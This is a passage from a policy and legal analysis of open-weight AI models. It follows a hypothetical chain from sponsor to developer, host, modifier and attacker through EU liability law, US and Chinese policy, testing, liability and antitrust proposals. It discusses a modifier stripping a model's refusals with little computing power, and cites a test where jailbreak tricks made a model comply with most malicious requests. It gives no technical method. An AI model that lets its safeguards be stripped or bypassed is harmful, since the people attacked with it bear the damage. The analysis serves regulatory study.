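Computing power is a bad measure of what D did, though, because a change that uses little of it can make the model comply with most dangerous requests. D's change arguably meets the Commission's general standard, a significant change in systemic risk, but falls short of its one-third threshold by a factor of thousands. A court could follow the general standard, because the Commission describes the threshold as only indicative. Until a court does, nobody has to assess the altered copy before D publishes it.

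A better rule might add a second test based on purpose. Someone who deliberately removes safeguards from a model with systemic risk and publishes the result could have a few basic duties, however little computing power they used. The rule would have little effect on anonymous uploaders, but it would give C a clear reason to refuse their files.

### Can the patient claim compensation?

The AI Act doesn't provide compensation, but the patient could seek it under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it now expressly covers software.

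The directive applies, through national laws, to products first supplied or put into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. Models published in the autumn, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, therefore seem to fall under the older rules. It is less clear how the date applies to a file that people keep downloading for years.

**Free software.** The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If B is a non-profit group that charges nothing, the patient probably has no claim against it under the directive. According to the preamble, contributing to such software or putting it in an open repository does not normally count as supplying a product. Charging a price does count, as does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

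Company-backed releases are less likely to qualify for this exclusion. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, and the preamble's examples include products that a company supplies "in the context of a sponsoring campaign". If A gives away B's model to promote its own chips, a court could treat the supply as commercial. A could also count as the manufacturer if it put its brand on the model. The same could apply to a company such as Meta that publishes weights under its own name to attract customers or developers.

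If a software firm builds B's free model into a product it sells to clinics, the patient can claim against the firm, but not B, for a defect in the model. This gives the firm a reason to test what it downloads. The patient has no such claim in this case, because E used the model directly.

The directive covers only some kinds of loss. The patient can claim for her injury, and the nurse can claim for her photographs because they were not professional data. The clinic can't claim for its lost records because the directive protects only natural persons. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A person depicted in a sexual deepfake could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for humiliation alone.

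**Whether the model was defective.** If B did act commercially, the next issue is whether its model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect, given how people can reasonably be expected to use it. B would argue that the model's refusals worked on the day of release and that D created the defect later, which is a valid defence. The patient would reply that the refusals were always easy to remove, and that B knew it. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result depends on whether a court thinks the public is entitled to expect an open model to resist tampering. B has the better argument when no developer knows how to make a model that does. Its argument would be weaker if B knew from a test that a modified copy was unusually dangerous.

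B's licence may also undermine the defence that the defect arose later. A manufacturer can't use that defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, and control includes changes that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open licence lets anyone modify the model, so the patient could argue that B had agreed to D's changes in advance. B would answer that general permission to modify the model is not consent to remove its safeguards.

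B could strengthen that answer by forbidding people to remove the safeguards. But the AI Act's exemption requires a licence that lets people modify the model freely, so B might gain a defence under the other law but lose this exemption. The Commission permits licences to forbid dangerous uses. Such a term would be safer for B but would apply less directly to D's changes.

D counts as a manufacturer only if the modification is substantial and D then supplies the altered model commercially, which excludes a hobbyist who uploads it for free. C might have to compensate the patient if it counts as a distributor and can't identify its supplier within a month, but the preamble's treatment of open repositories makes this doubtful.

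The patient may therefore have no claim under the directive against anyone who is likely to pay. If she can find D or E, she can still sue them under national laws on negligence and intentional harm. EU countries may also set up compensation schemes for people in her position, though the directive does not require them to.

### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It didn't rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Biden had requested the report in a 2023 executive order that also set reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration's AI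 Action Plan that July encouraged companies to publish open models.

Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restrictions again in July 2026, more because of concerns about China than about altered copies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable and of evading controls on Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department was investigating how Moonshot and other Chinese firms used the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Some officials had previously tried to impose what amounted to a ban on foreign open models, according to an Axios report cited in Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026).

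The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese companies that publish open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and 179 start-ups wrote to the administration that losing these models would be "a tax on intelligence". In August the White House put the measures on hold and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

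A ban on Chinese models could have made American platforms and cloud companies drop them. It would not have removed the copies people already had, or applied to someone like D, who altered an American model. Its main effect on safety would have been to make the next strong Chinese model harder to get. That would also have set back defenders somewhat, since some rely on such models, as Hugging Face did that month.

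The administration did act on chips in November. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are also clamping down on methods their Chinese rivals have relied on. These measures may slow future Chinese releases. The chip rule also comes closer than the AI Act to regulating a sponsor like A, since it can restrict who supplies computing power to whom. But it depends on where B is headquartered, so A would need no licence to help an American group publish a dangerous model.

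### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and has no exemption for open weights. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but the act does not require any developer to pass a test before publishing weights.

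B's model used about a seventeenth of the computing that would bring it under the law. The law would not cover D even if D altered a much larger model, because it defines a developer by how much computing that person has used or plans to use.

The definition covers people who train a model or initiate its training. If A only gave B a grant, the definition probably wouldn't cover A. If A ordered the training run and carried it out on its own chips, A would find it harder to claim that it had merely helped. A's revenue would also count towards the $500 million threshold if A controlled B, which stops a large company from avoiding the stricter duties by setting up a small subsidiary.

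New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It too is aimed at developers of large models, not those who only fund them. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and a funder there would likewise need to check whether "developer" covers anyone besides the organisation that trains the model.

These laws would require a company like Meta to explain how it handles the risks of a very large open model. They would not have helped the patient, whose attacker used a medium-sized model from a community group.

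### China's advice and its export rules

China has so far dealt with open-source developers mainly through guidance. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the country's first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee recommends that developers of open models work more closely with open-source communities to strengthen the rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and settle who has which security obligations.

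In the A-to-E case, that would mean B and C agreeing before the release on what B must disclose, which uses to prohibit, and who responds when someone reports D's copy. The advice is sensible and gives communities a role that the European rules mostly leave out, but nobody has to follow it, and a community's rules bind only the people who want to stay in it.

China's binding rules on generative AI services date from 2023. Özcan and colleagues found that they apply to both open and closed models but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities.

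Export controls could matter more. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged people to "encourage open-source", The Wire China (2026) reported. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the list now includes AI models and that companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the government considers the draft.

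Licensing a technology to someone abroad requires registration. A Chinese developer that publishes weights under an open licence offers that licence to everyone in the world, so the rule might apply. ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting an AI model. If publication counts, China would have a checkpoint before the weights of a listed model are released, which neither the EU nor the US has. Officials could use it to stop a dangerous release or to keep a valuable model in the country.

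### Mandatory testing

Amodei proposed mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has also called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, Shepard and Eastland reported in July. Bessent helped develop a related proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has outlined a similar idea.

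In the example, a regulator would run the test that A and B might skip. It could require them to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, without needing to find D or E. Testing is the only one of the three proposals that could stop the harm before anyone downloads the file.

The most serious objection is that a national law does not bind foreign developers. If American developers had to pass tests and Chinese ones did not, D could start from a Chinese model instead. The United States would lose some of its own open models, and E would still have much the same tool.

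This objection is strong for medium-sized models, which organisations in many countries can train. It is weaker for the most capable models, because nearly all the companies that make them are American or Chinese. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover most of them. In the meantime, a country could require its own hosting platforms to refuse untested models above a certain level. Many businesses would not go elsewhere to get those models, though determined users would.

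A regulator that relies on industry input also needs protection from industry influence. Companies that sell closed models would gain from tests that are hard for open models to pass, while chip companies would gain from easy ones.

### Liability for developers

Another approach is to let victims sue the original developer. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems under federal law. American victims now depend mainly on state law, under which a court may decide that someone else's crime breaks the causal link between the developer's release of the model and the injury.

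California's legislature passed a stricter rule in 2024, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The original developer of a very large model would have kept its safety duties for altered copies unless the person altering the model spent more than $10 million on computing, so the developer would have had to plan for people like D. Europe's one-third threshold also leaves small modifiers without duties, but it does not clearly make the original developer responsible for their changes.

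Liability gives a company a reason to test even when no regulator is watching, and it makes the people who gain from a release pay for the damage. But an open developer receives only a small part of the benefits. Suppose a company's open model would save hospitals, schools and small firms $500 million and cause $50 million in harm. If the company earns nothing from the model but must pay for all the harm, it will not publish, and the public loses a net benefit of $450 million. A closed developer faces the same problem to a lesser degree, because it can charge its users and cut off the dangerous ones.

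Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by making developers liable only for carelessness. B would owe nothing if it had competently tested a modified copy, published the results and found no large added risk, but it would have to pay if it had skipped the test or hidden a bad result. The same rule could apply to a sponsor that supplied most of the computing power, which would stop A from avoiding liability by working through a group with no money.

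Even then, liability works poorly for the worst cases. No developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a release that might cause one little more than a release that might do just enough harm to bankrupt the company. Liability also works only if someone can find out which model the attacker used.

### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* starts with a different concern, the popularity of Chinese models. They made up 41% of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The think tank says developers prefer Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights irregularly, so developers can't plan around the next release.

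Leading American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection on the condition that companies using it publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

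The exchange has some advantages for safety. Companies would get something they want in return for outside evaluations, and they could share information about attacks. Users would also get alternatives to models with weak safeguards. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. That difference matters for a business that installs a model unchanged, but it would disappear once D had removed the refusals from both.

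The proposal's main weakness is that to replace Chinese models, the released models must be at least as capable as the best open model available, and those are the releases most likely to add to what an attacker can do. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. As Chinese models improve, American companies would have to publish more capable ones to keep up, even if defences had not improved.

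The release schedule would add to the pressure on evaluators to pass models. Failing a model would put the company's legal protection at risk and leave customers waiting, so everyone involved would have a reason to hope for a pass. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a company keep its protection when a model fails, as long as the company publishes a weaker model or explains the delay. But that would make releases less predictable, and predictability is the main benefit developers are supposed to get from the deal.
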